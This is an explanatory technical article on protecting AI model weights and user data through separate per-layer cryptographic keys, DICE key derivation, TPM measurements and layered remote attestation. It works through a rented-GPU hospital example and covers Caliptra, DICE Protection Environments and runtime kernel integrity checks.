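# Separate keys and layered attestation for compartmentalising AI systems

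## What an AI stack must protect, and the basic tools

Compartmentalisation in computer security means dividing a system so that an intruder who breaks into one part does not automatically gain access to the rest. Engineers do it with separate user accounts, separate networks and locked rooms. An AI service also needs separation between the layers of its stack, because hardware, firmware, operating system and applications each depend on the layers beneath them. One technique is to give each layer its own cryptographic keys. Another is layered attestation, in which the machine produces signed evidence of what it is running, from the bottom layer up, and a remote party checks it before trusting the machine with anything valuable.

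### A language model on rented machines

Take a company that has trained a large language model and wants to sell access to it. It owns no data centre, so it rents machines with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) from a cloud provider. A hospital buys access. Its doctors use the model to summarise patient records, and the model can query the hospital's database through a software tool. From the bottom up, the stack looks roughly like this:

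| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Processor, GPU and security chip, some with keys fixed in at manufacture | Chip makers |
| Firmware | Starts the hardware and hands over to the bootloader | Chip makers, service provider |
| Bootloader | Chooses and loads an operating system kernel | Service provider |
| Hypervisor and host system | Splits the machine into virtual machines for rent | Service provider |
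| Guest operating system | Runs inside one virtual machine; manages its memory, files and GPU driver | Model owner |
| Inference server | Loads the model and turns prompts into outputs | Model owner |
| Agent tools | Programs the model can call, such as a database query | Model owner or data owner |

The GPU fits this column badly. It is a second computer with its own firmware, attached to the side.

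On an ordinary machine, a lower layer can read whatever the layers above it hold in memory. The hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it hosts, and so can a dishonest administrator or an intruder who controls the hypervisor. In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware encrypts the memory to keep the host from reading it.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes what each of the three parties sharing this machine wants. The model owner wants to keep the model's weights and architecture secret from the other two. The data owner, here the hospital, wants the same for its prompts and the model's outputs. The service provider wants to host the system while assuring both customers that it cannot see this information.

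Encryption alone cannot protect the model weights and patient records. Inference consists of operations such as matrix multiplications, which need the actual values of weights and inputs. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. The weights and records must therefore be unencrypted somewhere in the stack while the model runs, and the designer must limit which layers can access them.

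Four kinds of secret need this protection, and they behave differently when stolen:

- **Model weights**, the learned numbers that make up the model, are huge and long-lived, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.
- **Prompts and outputs** may exist for seconds, but a leaked patient record stays leaked.
- **Tool credentials**, such as the password to the hospital's database, are short strings that an administrator can replace once somebody notices the theft.
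- **Signing keys** let a machine or a company prove its identity, so a thief can impersonate the owner.

Now suppose the company protects all of this with one key. The inference server needs the key to decrypt the weights, the tool layer needs it to unlock the database password, and the guest operating system needs it to open the disk. An attacker can then steal the key from whichever layer is weakest. A bug in the database tool, which constantly handles text from outside, would expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that one key should not cover too many copies of a model, because anyone who obtains it may be able to read everything it ever encrypted. They add that AI poses a particular problem because weights are so large that heavy reuse of one key can exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely handle.

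With separate keys, the same bug exposes only the database password, provided the tool layer cannot reach or recompute the other keys. But an attacker who compromises the hypervisor can still read keys from the memory of every layer above it unless the hardware prevents this.

### Why the weights matter most

Of the four secrets, policy work has concentrated on the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from a US research organisation, is the standard account. Weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training. The computing for training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights needs none of this. To run the model, he needs only its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power for inference, which RAND put at under half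 a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring and usage limits. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

Weights are also unusually suited to protection by keys, because they are a single digital object with few legitimate readers. Research know-how is less suited, because it is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds. Keys on a server can't stop someone from passing on some of it in a short conversation.

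RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, one at SL2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and one at SL3 crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the few most capable states. The levels are based on a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, and were not tested by attacking a reference system. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Their views ranged from thinking SL3 measures were enough against any attacker to thinking nothing would ever be enough against the strongest states.

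They did agree that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights. Confidential computing processes data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the host's operating system and operator cannot read. In mid-2024 RAND called the technology nascent and not ready for production, but included it in SL4 on three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attack, which GPU versions at the time did not. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it. Finally, the TEE must run only signed code that auditors have examined beforehand and that outputs only the model's response.

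Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic endorse this advice, but their endorsement adds little independent support because Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

AI hardware has improved since 2024, but it does not yet meet SL5, the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a first draft from a cross-industry task force, aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It calls for each AI chip to hold its own keys in a secure element that the host computer cannot access, and to resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. It finds that current commercial chips fall short of this. For example, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on a TEE in the main processor, and vendors' threat models exclude physical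 attacks.

Both documents also back up encryption with a limit on outgoing data that needs no keys. RAND proposes that hardware cap the data leaving a weight store at, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year, and Thiergart and colleagues put a similar cap on the rooms and networks that hold weights. The cap still works if an attacker takes over a program that is allowed to read the weights, a case in which encryption doesn't help. It assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs customers need.

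RAND's scheme calls for two "independent security layers" at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which must hold even if all the others have completely failed. The layers of a software stack are not independent in this sense, because the inference server's safety normally depends on the kernel's, and the kernel's on the firmware's. Giving each of the seven stack layers its own key limits the damage from a break-in but does not make the layers independent.

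### Hashes, keys and signatures

A **hash function** turns input of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the common SHA-256. The same input always gives the same value, and changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated value. Nobody should be able to find an input that produces a given value, or two inputs that produce the same value. A hash can therefore be used to identify a file by its exact contents.

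A **key derivation function** (KDF) makes new keys from an existing secret and some further input, such as a label. From a master secret *K* the company could compute

`K_weights = KDF(K, "weights")` and `K_tools = KDF(K, "tools")`

Someone who steals *K* can calculate both `K_tools` and `K_weights`, but someone who steals only `K_tools` can't calculate *K* or `K_weights`. DICE, a standard for deriving each boot layer's secret from the previous layer's secret, relies on this asymmetry. It uses a fingerprint of the layer's code in place of the example's label.

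A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and the message unaltered. To find out whose public key it is, the checker can use a **certificate**, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a given holder. In a **certificate chain**, for example, a chip maker's top-level key signs the certificate for a factory key, and the factory key signs the certificate for an individual chip. A hospital that trusts the chip maker's public key can then check a signature from a chip it has never encountered.

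A signature does not show when it was made. An attacker could record a healthy machine's signed report on Monday, break into the machine, and present the old report on Friday. To prevent this, the checking party sends a **nonce**, an unpredictable number used only once, which the machine must include in the report it signs. A report containing Friday's nonce was therefore signed on Friday.

### Measurements and the TPM

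*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines a **measurement** as a cryptographic hash of a program, configuration file or similar item. The term also covers the checks some tools make on a running system's state. In a **chain of trust**, each component measures the next before handing over control, so the firmware measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel.

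The results need a home that later software cannot rewrite, and most servers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It began as a small separate chip, and manufacturers increasingly build it into the main processor. As Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, explain, a TPM does two relevant things. It stores keys and uses them only under set conditions, and it keeps a bank of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only "extend" the register, and the TPM then computes

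`new value = hash(old value joined to new measurement)`

Some of these registers go back to their starting value only when the machine powers down. Suppose one starts at zero and the example machine boots:

1. The firmware hashes the bootloader, gets *m₁* and sends it to the TPM. The register becomes `R₁ = hash(0 ‖ m₁)`, where ‖ means "joined to".
2. The bootloader hashes the kernel, gets *m₂* and sends that. The register becomes `R₂ = hash(R₁ ‖ m₂)`.

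The final value *R₂* depends on both programs and on their order. If an attacker has swapped the kernel, the bootloader measures the substitute before starting it, so the register holds a different value. Once running, the substitute can extend the register further, but to set it to *R₂* it would need to find an input that hashes to *R₂*, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

Attestation does not stop the false kernel from running. As Thomas and colleagues put it, attestation "discloses rather than defeats" an attack. But even if no one acts on the disclosure, the TPM can withhold a key, because the conditions on using the key may include register values. A disk key tied to the value *R₂* stays locked when the register holds any other value, which is called sealing.

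A TPM records the measurements other components send it but does not inspect those components. If an attacker controls the firmware that takes the first measurement, that firmware can send the correct *m₁* and then start a different bootloader, and the register will still contain the expected value. The first component in the chain is therefore a **root of trust**, which everyone must trust because nothing beneath it can check it. As an example of a real firmware attack, Bartock and colleagues cite LoJax, malware discovered in 2018 that lived in a machine's firmware, survived reinstallation of the operating system and evaded standard virus scans run from the kernel.

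They recommend keeping the root as small as possible and prefer hardware, since an attacker can overwrite a root that consists only of firmware. However, nobody can patch a mistake in permanent read-only code. The root is part of the **trusted computing base**, which is all the components whose failure would break the security guarantee. For the hospital's records on an ordinary rented machine, that base covers nearly every row of the table above, including the provider's hypervisor.

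### One attestation exchange

Registers are of little use to a hospital or a model owner until somebody can check them from a distance. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, supply the vocabulary that most later work uses. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, though this one is informational and prescribes no particular protocol. It names three main roles. The **attester** produces evidence about itself. The **verifier** judges the evidence. The **relying party** uses the verdict to decide something. (The word has a looser sense in AI governance, where RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies "attestation" to assurances about a model's fairness or performance. That has nothing to do with signed evidence from a machine.)

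Protecting a machine-learning model is one of the use cases that Birkholz and colleagues list. In the running example the rented machine is the attester, and the relying party is a key service that belongs to the model owner and holds the key to the encrypted weights. An exchange could go as follows:

1. The machine requests the weight key, and the verifier issues a fresh nonce.
2. The machine's TPM signs the current register values together with the nonce. This is the evidence.
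3. The machine sends the evidence to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate chain, checks the nonce, and compares the register values with the reference values for approved software. It returns a signed result.
5. The key service applies its own policy to that result and either releases the key or refuses.

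This arrangement is called the "background-check" model, after an employer who asks a third party about an applicant. In the "passport" model, the machine first sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to any number of relying parties. The relying party then needs no live connection to the verifier, but the result it receives may be older.

A valid attestation result does not guarantee that a system is uncompromised. The nonce proves that the evidence was signed recently, but the measurements in it may date from a boot weeks earlier, so they will not show an attacker who has since taken over the running kernel. The verifier also depends on the manufacturer having kept its keys safe, since anyone who obtains an attestation key can forge evidence.

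That last risk is the shared-key problem within a single machine. If the bootloader and the kernel can both use the same signing key, a compromised kernel can sign a false report that it is intact. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require each measuring component to be isolated from the component it measures. In their layered example, the read-only boot code signs the claims about the bootloader, or stores them where the bootloader cannot alter them, and the bootloader signs the claims about the kernel. Each layer then needs a signing key that the next layer up cannot obtain.

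## Deriving a different key for each boot layer

A machine can give each boot layer its own key while storing only one secret in hardware. During startup, it computes each layer's key from that secret and the layer's code. The usual method is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body. TCG wrote it for components without a TPM, such as small microcontrollers, but chip makers are now building it into data-centre processors too.

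### Measure, derive, certify, lock, hand over

The chain starts from a Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random number that differs on every chip and is usually stored in fuses. Only DICE, typically a small program in read-only memory (ROM), may read it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) requires DICE to hash the first code that runs after it and combine the hash with the UDS using a one-way function. The result is the code's Compound Device Identifier (CDI), which is a secret despite its name.

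Google's *Open Profile for DICE* fills in details that the standard leaves open. It sets out this sequence:

1. The ROM measures the first firmware and computes the firmware's CDI from the measurement and the UDS.
2. It derives a public and private key pair from the UDS.
3. It locks the UDS, so that nothing can read it until the next reset.
4. It derives another key pair from the CDI.
5. With the UDS private key, it signs a certificate for the CDI public key. The certificate also lists the firmware's measurements.
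6. It destroys the UDS private key.
7. It starts the firmware and passes it the CDI and the certificate.

The firmware repeats the sequence for the bootloader, using its own CDI in place of the UDS, and erases or locks that CDI before handing over control. The manufacturer certifies the UDS public key at the factory, so a verifier can follow the signatures from the manufacturer up to the top layer and read each layer's measurements. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a public review draft, defines standard certificate fields for these measurements.

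A TPM records measurements in registers and checks them before it releases a key. DICE uses the measurement as an input when it derives the key, so a modified kernel never receives the original kernel's key.

### Two secrets for each layer

Google's profile gives each layer one secret for attestation and, optionally, another for sealing. The attestation secret is

`CDI_Attest[n+1] = KDF(32, CDI_Attest[n], all_inputs, "CDI_Attest")`

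Here 32 is the length of the output in bytes, and `CDI_Attest[n]` is the secret of the layer below. For the first layer, the UDS takes its place. The value `all_inputs` is `H(code ‖ config ‖ authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden)`, a hash of five values joined end to end:

- **code**: a hash of the layer's program
- **config**: security settings, such as whether debug ports are open
- **authority**: a hash representing the public keys that may sign the layer's code
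- **mode**: one byte for "not configured", "normal", "debug" or "recovery"
- **hidden**: an optional value that appears in no certificate

This secret would be a poor choice for encrypting a disk, because it changes with every software update and the new version could not read the old data. The sealing secret therefore leaves out the code and the configuration:

`CDI_Seal[n+1] = KDF(32, CDI_Seal[n], stable_inputs, "CDI_Seal")`

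Here `stable_inputs` is `H(authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden)`. The resulting secret stays the same across updates, but any program signed by the same authority can obtain it. Sealing therefore depends on verified boot, in which each layer checks the next layer's signature before starting it. Without verified boot, the authority value is all zeros, and an attacker's kernel would receive the same sealing secret as the real one.

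Suppose the kernel in the hospital example starts both the inference server and the database tool, and the same company signed both. Under the formula, their attestation secrets differ because their code differs, but their sealing secrets are identical unless the designer uses the hidden input to tell them apart. Otherwise, an intruder in the database tool could unseal the inference server's data. Google lists this kind of separation among the uses of the hidden input.

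### A kernel update in a four-layer chain

Suppose DICE runs at every layer, from firmware through bootloader and kernel to inference server, and the company installs a new kernel but changes nothing else.

| Layer | Code | Attestation secret and key pair | Certificate | Sealing secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Firmware | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 2. Bootloader | Same | Same | Same | Same |
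| 3. Kernel | **New** | **New** | **New**, signed with the same bootloader key | Same |
| 4. Inference server | Same | **New** | **New**, signed with the new kernel key | Same |

The inference server gets a new attestation secret even though its code has not changed, because the kernel's secret is an input to it. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes the same effect in Android phones, where every combination of firmware produces its own set of identities. This adds some administration, because an outside service that stored the inference server's old public key must replace it with the new one, which it can check through the certificates.

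### What a thief can compute from one stolen secret

An attacker who steals CDI[n] can't compute CDI[n−1], the secret of the layer below, even if they also know every measurement, public key and certificate on the machine.

The proof needs one standard assumption about the key derivation function: as long as its secret input is random and unknown, nobody can feasibly distinguish its outputs for different measurements and labels from independent random strings.

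1. The UDS is random and unknown, so CDI[1] looks like a random string and can serve as the secret input for CDI[2]. The same reasoning carries up the chain to CDI[n−1].
2. The thief holds values that depend on CDI[n−1], namely CDI[n] and the public key of layer n−1. Both come from outputs of the function, under different labels. Anything above layer n he could compute from CDI[n] anyway.
3. Replace those outputs with truly random strings. They now contain no information about CDI[n−1], and the thief can only guess among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.
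4. If he did noticeably better with the real outputs, his method would tell them apart from random strings, which contradicts the assumption.

The thief can't compute any lower secret either. If he had CDI[n−2], he could combine it with the known measurement to get CDI[n−1], which he can't compute. By the same argument, if the same kernel starts two programs with different code, their attestation secrets look independent, so a thief who has one can't compute the other.

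The proof fails if the UDS is guessable, because the attacker could compute the chain from each candidate and compare the result with the secret he stole. Google therefore requires a UDS of at least 256 random bits, and TCG notes that no derived key can be stronger than the UDS. The proof also covers only what an attacker can calculate, so it doesn't protect CDI[n−1] if buggy firmware leaves it in memory where he can read it.

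The derivation does not protect the layers above n. A thief who has CDI[n] can combine it with the next layer's published measurements to compute CDI[n+1], then CDI[n+2], and so on. A hidden input would stop someone who had stolen only CDI[n], but not an intruder who controls layer n, because layer n's software needs that input to derive CDI[n+1].

He can also derive layer n's private signing key and issue false certificates for the layers above. For example, if he had the bootloader's secret, he could run a malicious kernel on his own computer and present certificates, all with valid signatures, showing the approved kernel running on the rented server.

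### Patching the layer, and the sealed data that a patch misses

Suppose an intruder exploits a kernel bug and copies the kernel's attestation secret. The company then fixes the bug. The new kernel has a new measurement and so a new secret, which the machine computes from the bootloader's secret. The intruder doesn't have the bootloader's secret, so he can't compute the new one, and the secret he copied is out of date.

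The fix works only if verifiers stop accepting the old kernel, because the intruder can still use the stolen secret to impersonate it. The fix must also change the lowest layer whose secret leaked, or a layer beneath it. If the company updated only the inference server, the intruder could calculate the server's new secret from the stolen kernel secret.

Fixing firmware near the bottom of the chain can also invalidate the device's certificate. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, in *DICE★* (2021), describe the common arrangement in which the manufacturer certifies a key derived from the first firmware layer's CDI. Fixing that layer changes the key, and the manufacturer may have to recall devices to issue new certificates. In Google's profile, the manufacturer certifies a key derived from the UDS, so the key stays the same after a firmware fix. This requires more cryptographic code in the ROM, which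 can't be patched.

A stolen sealing secret is harder to deal with. The sealing formula doesn't include the kernel's code, so the patch doesn't change the secret, and the intruder can still use the stolen copy to open data that the patched kernel seals. The company could change the hidden input, for instance by raising a counter, and re-encrypt everything under the new secret.

Google's profile also describes **versioned sealing keys**, which need an extra hardware component. Before starting the kernel, the bootloader gives this component the kernel's version number and a seed derived from the bootloader's own sealing secret, then destroys its copy of the seed. The kernel can get keys from the component for its own version and any earlier version, but not for later ones.

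Suppose the intruder broke into version 7 and took all the keys they could obtain. After the update, version 8 decrypts the data with key 7 and encrypts it again with key 8. The intruder can't calculate key 8 from the kernel's sealing secret, because the seed for that key came from the bootloader's sealing secret. Booting the old kernel again doesn't help either, because the component won't give version 7 the newer key. But an intruder who copied the encrypted model weights before the update can still decrypt that copy with key 7.

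### Layers that stay in memory

A bootloader can erase its secret before it finishes, but a kernel or hypervisor keeps running and needs its CDI to derive CDIs for any further programs it starts. Google requires such a layer to protect the secret from everything above it for as long as the layer runs. The layer also must not offer a service that uses the secret on a program's behalf. If the database tool could ask the kernel to derive any key it named, it could get those keys without stealing the kernel's secret.

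The strength of the separation therefore varies along the chain. An intruder in the database tool can't find the bootloader's secret in memory if the bootloader erased it. The kernel's secret remains in memory, protected by the kernel's memory protection, but a single kernel bug may expose it along with the keys of every program the kernel started.

Designers can reduce the damage by giving the top layer fewer secrets. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a design in which untrusted software receives only its own key pair and the certificates, without the CDI or the device's main private key. An intruder who compromises that software can steal its key pair but can't derive others.

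DICE also measures code only when it loads. An attacker who takes over a running program without changing its stored file keeps the program's legitimate keys. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes an attack that exploits a gap of this kind, between when code is checked and when it is used. The attack targets the top firmware layer, which commonly contains the device's application, so it applies to every variant of DICE attestation the paper considers.

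### Keeping the secrets in a separate component

The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment* (2024), a review draft, moves the secrets out of the layers altogether. An isolated component, the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), holds the CDIs and private keys. The other components send it commands and receive a **handle**, a reference that is useless without the DPE. In the draft's example, two pieces of firmware use it as follows:

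1. The ROM gives the DPE the UDS and the hash of firmware 1. The DPE derives a CDI, keeps it and returns a handle.
2. The ROM starts firmware 1 and passes it the handle. Firmware 1 sends the DPE the hash of firmware 2, receives a new handle and starts firmware 2 with it.
3. Firmware 2 receives a challenge from a verifier. It asks the DPE to certify a signing key and sign the challenge, then returns the signature and the certificates.

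Each handle works once, within one session, and the DPE issues a new one for the next command. An intruder in firmware 2 can obtain signatures while he controls it, but he can't copy the CDI and keep using it from another machine after the company removes him.

The Trusted Computing Group's announcement of the specification, *New computing specification secures sensitive information while enhancing device performance* (2025), states that firmware "no longer needs to be trusted to carry out sensitive DICE operations". The draft cautions, however, that a DPE does not fully compensate for weaknesses in firmware. In its example, firmware 1 supplies the hash of firmware 2, so an attacker who controls firmware 1 can send the DPE a false hash, as he could with a TPM.

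The protection also depends on where the DPE runs. TCG allows it to run in a separate security chip, a trusted execution environment, a hypervisor or even an operating system kernel, where a kernel bug could still expose the secrets. A DPE may also keep its starting secret for the whole session, in which case an attacker who broke into it could derive the entire chain.

It would keep that secret for a feature called **predictive sealing**, which is another way to solve the problem with updates. Before an update, software can have the DPE encrypt data for the measurements the machine will have afterwards. The DPE won't decrypt the data until the machine has started the new version. The sealing key can then depend on the code, and a key stolen from the old version won't open data sealed for the new one.

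Trusted Firmware-M, a firmware project for Arm chips, includes open-source code for a DPE, but its *DICE Protection Environment* labels the service a work in progress.

### Caliptra, a DICE chain for data-centre chips

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers build into larger chips, including processors, GPUs, network cards and storage drives. It has its own small processor, separate from the one that runs customers' software. The specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024, revised July 2025) lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors and records commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. By the specification's figures, Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and produces its DICE chain in under 200 milliseconds.

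CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, sets out five levels of keys:

| Key | What goes into it | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The UDS | Chip vendor |
| LDevID | The UDS and random bits that the owner can add | IDevID key |
| AliasFMC | The LDevID secret, first firmware stage, debug state and owner's public keys | LDevID key |
| AliasRT | The first stage's secret and the main (runtime) firmware | AliasFMC key |
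| DPE | Measurements of other software on the chip | AliasRT key |

The LDevID is meant to restore security after a theft of the UDS, which DICE alone can't do. Someone in the supply chain might copy the UDS before the chip reaches its buyer and then derive every key in the DICE chain. When the chip arrives, the owner can burn new random bits, called field entropy, into its fuses. The next LDevID depends on those bits, which the thief doesn't know.

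This works only if the owner registers the new LDevID over a connection that the thief can't intercept. The thief can sign with the IDevID key, so a valid IDevID signature isn't enough to show that an LDevID is genuine. After registration, the owner must refuse any other LDevID, even one signed with the IDevID key. The chip has two 16-byte slots for field entropy, and nobody can erase them, so a second-hand buyer may find both full.

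Caliptra's designers assumed that an attacker going after the most valuable secrets controls all the replaceable software on the chip, including Caliptra's own firmware. They therefore put the UDS, the CDIs and the main private keys in a hardware vault that software can use but not read. Caliptra also contains a DPE, which it uses to sign for other parts of the chip.

But Caliptra relies on those other parts for accurate measurements. Each piece of firmware on the main chip sends Caliptra the next piece's measurement before starting that piece. Caliptra's ROM can hold eight measurements until its main firmware is running. If the chip loads more than eight, it must switch off attestation until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

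### Extending the chain to confidential virtual machines

The chains so far mostly end in firmware, well below the software that handles model weights. Ferro, Sisinni and colleagues, in *DICE-anchored Realms on Arm CCA* (2026), propose carrying one up to a virtual machine. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) runs confidential virtual machines called Realms. It can already sign a report of what a Realm contained when it started. It doesn't give the Realm keys that depend on those contents, which the new design would add:

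1. The boot ROM measures the Monitor, the most privileged firmware, and derives CDI₀ for it from the UDS.
2. The Monitor measures the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the firmware that creates and isolates Realms, and derives CDI₁.
3. For each Realm, the RMM derives CDI₂ from CDI₁, the Realm's initial contents and its configuration. A further value gives two otherwise identical Realms different secrets.

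The RMM keeps CDI₂ private and derives two keys from it, one for signing attestation reports and one for proving the Realm's identity in network connections. It signs on the Realm's behalf, so an intruder inside the Realm could request signatures but not take the keys. A party that already knows the identity key needs no separate report, because only a Realm that started in the expected state can use it.

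The case study is an AI system on a device outside the data centre. The Realm contains the model's encrypted weights, its system prompt and the PyTorch software that runs it. The ordinary operating system handles the user interface and the network. In one application, a manufacturer seals a maintenance-prediction model to the customer's device so that the customer can't extract it.

In this design, a new version of the RMM changes CDI₁ and therefore every Realm's CDI₂, so a Realm could no longer open weights sealed under the old secret. Google's separate sealing secret avoids this problem. Ferro and colleagues leave to future work a protocol that would let a new RMM derive the keys of valid older versions. They call the added delay marginal but report no measurements to support this.

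### Checking the code by proof

Every key in a DICE chain depends on a few thousand lines of code in the lowest layer being correct. A memory error there could leak the UDS, and a bug in the code that writes certificates could let malicious firmware obtain a certificate for good firmware.

Tao and colleagues therefore wrote the DICE engine and the first firmware layer in a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program, then translated it into ordinary C. They proved that the code does what the standard requires and makes no memory errors. They also proved that secrets don't flow directly into its outputs or influence which instructions it executes or which memory addresses it uses. The last property blocks attacks that infer a key from timing or cache behaviour. On an STM32 microcontroller, the verified version was about as small as an unverified, handwritten one and booted about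 as fast.

The proofs still rely on trusting some components, including the proof tools, the C compiler, the hardware-specific functions that lock the UDS and the manufacturer's certificate system. They also do not cover attackers who cause errors by physically disturbing the chip. *PulseCore* (Ebner, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) later also presented a verified implementation of the DPE.

### Replacing a signature algorithm fixed in silicon

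Designers may need to replace the signature algorithms in DICE chains during a chip's lifetime. Google's profile uses Ed25519 by default and also accepts ECDSA. Both rely on elliptic curves, so a sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key. An attacker with such a computer could forge certificates for any layer. Each private key is a one-way output of a CDI, however, so the attacker still couldn't recover the CDIs or unseal data.

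The main replacement is ML-DSA, a US standard based on mathematical structures called lattices. Google's profile accepts its two stronger versions, ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87. Caliptra 2.1 puts two signatures in each certificate, one ECDSA and one ML-DSA-87. If a verifier requires both signatures to be valid, a forger must break both algorithms.

Designers still have good reason not to build a chip that can only ever use ML-DSA, because researchers may one day find a weakness in it too. Caliptra's double signatures, which use ECDSA and ML-DSA, would help if someone found a way to break one of the two with an ordinary computer. They would help less against a quantum attack on ML-DSA, because a quantum computer capable of it might well break ECDSA too. Caliptra also has fuse settings for checking firmware with LMS, a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions.

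A device's identity key is harder to replace than the keys that sign Caliptra's firmware. For the firmware keys, the chip stores hashes of the accepted public keys in fuses, and the vendor can revoke one and move to the next. For the identity key, the UDS can stay, since the same secret can seed an ML-DSA key as easily as an Ed25519 key. But the code that derives the identity key and signs with it is in ROM, so a device whose ROM supports only Ed25519 can't switch to ML-DSA.

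TCG permits a DICE that its manufacturer can update. These updates don't appear in the CDI, so a verifier can't detect them and must trust the manufacturer's update process. On older chips, Google allows the first firmware to treat its own CDI as the UDS of a new chain, which could use ML-DSA. That firmware must then never change, because changing it would also change the new identity.

Either way, somebody has to certify the new public key. If the only evidence that the key belongs to the chip is a signature made with the old algorithm, the owner must collect that signature before anyone can forge one.

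## Measuring a running system in an order that can be trusted

DICE and the TPM's boot measurements can miss an intruder who breaks in after a machine has started. To detect such an intruder, software must inspect the machine while it runs. That software relies on a kernel the intruder may control, so the order of the checks also matters. Thomas and colleagues built a system that makes such checks on a machine that filters email, then attacked it to see what the system would detect.

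### What boot measurements miss

Suppose an attacker exploits a kernel bug on the rented machine in the hospital example three weeks after it boots. The TPM registers still hold the approved values, so the key service would release the weight key to a machine the attacker controls.

Malicious code inside a kernel, known as a **rootkit**, can also defeat checks on the programs above it. A program that hashes a file has to ask the kernel for the file's contents. A rootkit can give that program the approved file and give the inference server a different one. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) gives the example of a kernel that hides a folder of malware from a virus checker, so the checker finds nothing even though nobody has tampered with it.

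Even a reliable check on a running machine shows only its state at that moment. Pendergrass and McGill (2013), in *LKIM*, note that an attacker could steal a cryptographic key in microseconds and restore the kernel before the next check. They recommend a fresh check as part of each decision to grant the machine access. In the hospital example, the key service would request a kernel check just before each release of the weight key.

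### Checking a running kernel

LKIM, the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer, comes from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and the US National Security Agency. It can't simply hash the kernel's memory, because much of that memory changes all the time. It works in three stages:

1. From the kernel's file on disk, LKIM works out what the kernel should look like in memory. It simulates the loading process, including the changes that Linux makes to its own code to suit the processor. It then records a hash of the code and the expected contents of important data structures.
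2. It reads the running kernel's memory, following the links from one data structure to the next, and records what it finds.
3. It compares the two records and raises an alarm if they are inconsistent.

For example, the kernel keeps records of the files on a disk, and each record points to the function that reads the file. A rootkit could redirect some of those pointers to its own function, which leaves out whatever the attacker wants to hide. LKIM can check that every record points to the genuine function. It doesn't need to recognise the rootkit, so it can catch one that nobody has seen before.

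Some other tools take their baseline from a running machine that users believe is healthy. If that machine already has a rootkit, the rootkit becomes part of the baseline. LKIM avoids this by taking its baseline from the file on disk, but administrators must update its configuration along with the kernel, or it may raise false alarms.

An attacker who wants to keep control of a kernel has to leave a lasting change in it, and Thomas and colleagues argue that there are relatively few places to make one. LKIM checks those places, but it can't detect an attacker who removes the changes before the check runs.

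### A message filter designed for attestation

Thomas and colleagues built a machine that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs handle each message in turn. The first receives it, the second rewrites its headers, the third decides whether it may leave, and the fourth sends it on. An attacker might try to make a message skip a stage, change the rules in a configuration file or replace one of the programs.

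The design follows five maxims:

1. Restrict how programs interact, so that the properties in question depend on a small part of the system that can be measured. The filter uses SELinux, a Linux feature that controls which files and programs each process may use. Each stage can read only from the stage before it and write only to the stage after it.
2. Keep rechecking any long-lived service that handles untrusted input, and make other programs short-lived. The filter starts new processes for every message, so a malicious message can't affect how the filter handles the next one. The kernel can't restart for every message, so LKIM rechecks it.
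3. Don't let attestation depend on a secret that a brief intrusion could expose. Repairing the kernel doesn't take back a key that the intruder has copied.
4. Make every attestation show that it came from the genuine attestation software on a correctly booted machine.
5. Avoid circular dependencies, and measure each layer before the layers that depend on it.

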